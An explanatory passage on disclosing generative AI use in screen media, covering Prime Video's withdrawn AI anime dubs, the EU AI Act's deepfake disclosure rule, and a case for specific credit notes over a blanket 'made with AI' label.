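In late 2025, Prime Video offered AI-generated English dubs of several anime titles, including *Banana Fish*, and labelled them "AI beta" in the list of languages. Fans and voice actors objected to the flat delivery and the loss of work, and Amazon soon removed the English dubs. The label may have helped start the backlash. That risk gives studios a commercial reason to say little about their use of AI, even though most people in Pew's survey want to be told.

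From August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act is due to require anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles real people, places or events and could be mistaken for authentic. Obviously fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing. The rule might cover a convincing copy of Köstendil, but probably not an invented castle.

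A simple "made with AI" label would not distinguish *House of David*, which had a few minutes of AI footage in its first season, from *Castle Walls*, which used AI for much of its visual work. Netflix counts roughly 300 titles that used generative AI in 2026, and if all of them carried the same label, viewers would soon learn to ignore it. Viewers could instead learn from a short note in the credits whether AI made the backgrounds, characters or voices, and whether it copied a real actor.
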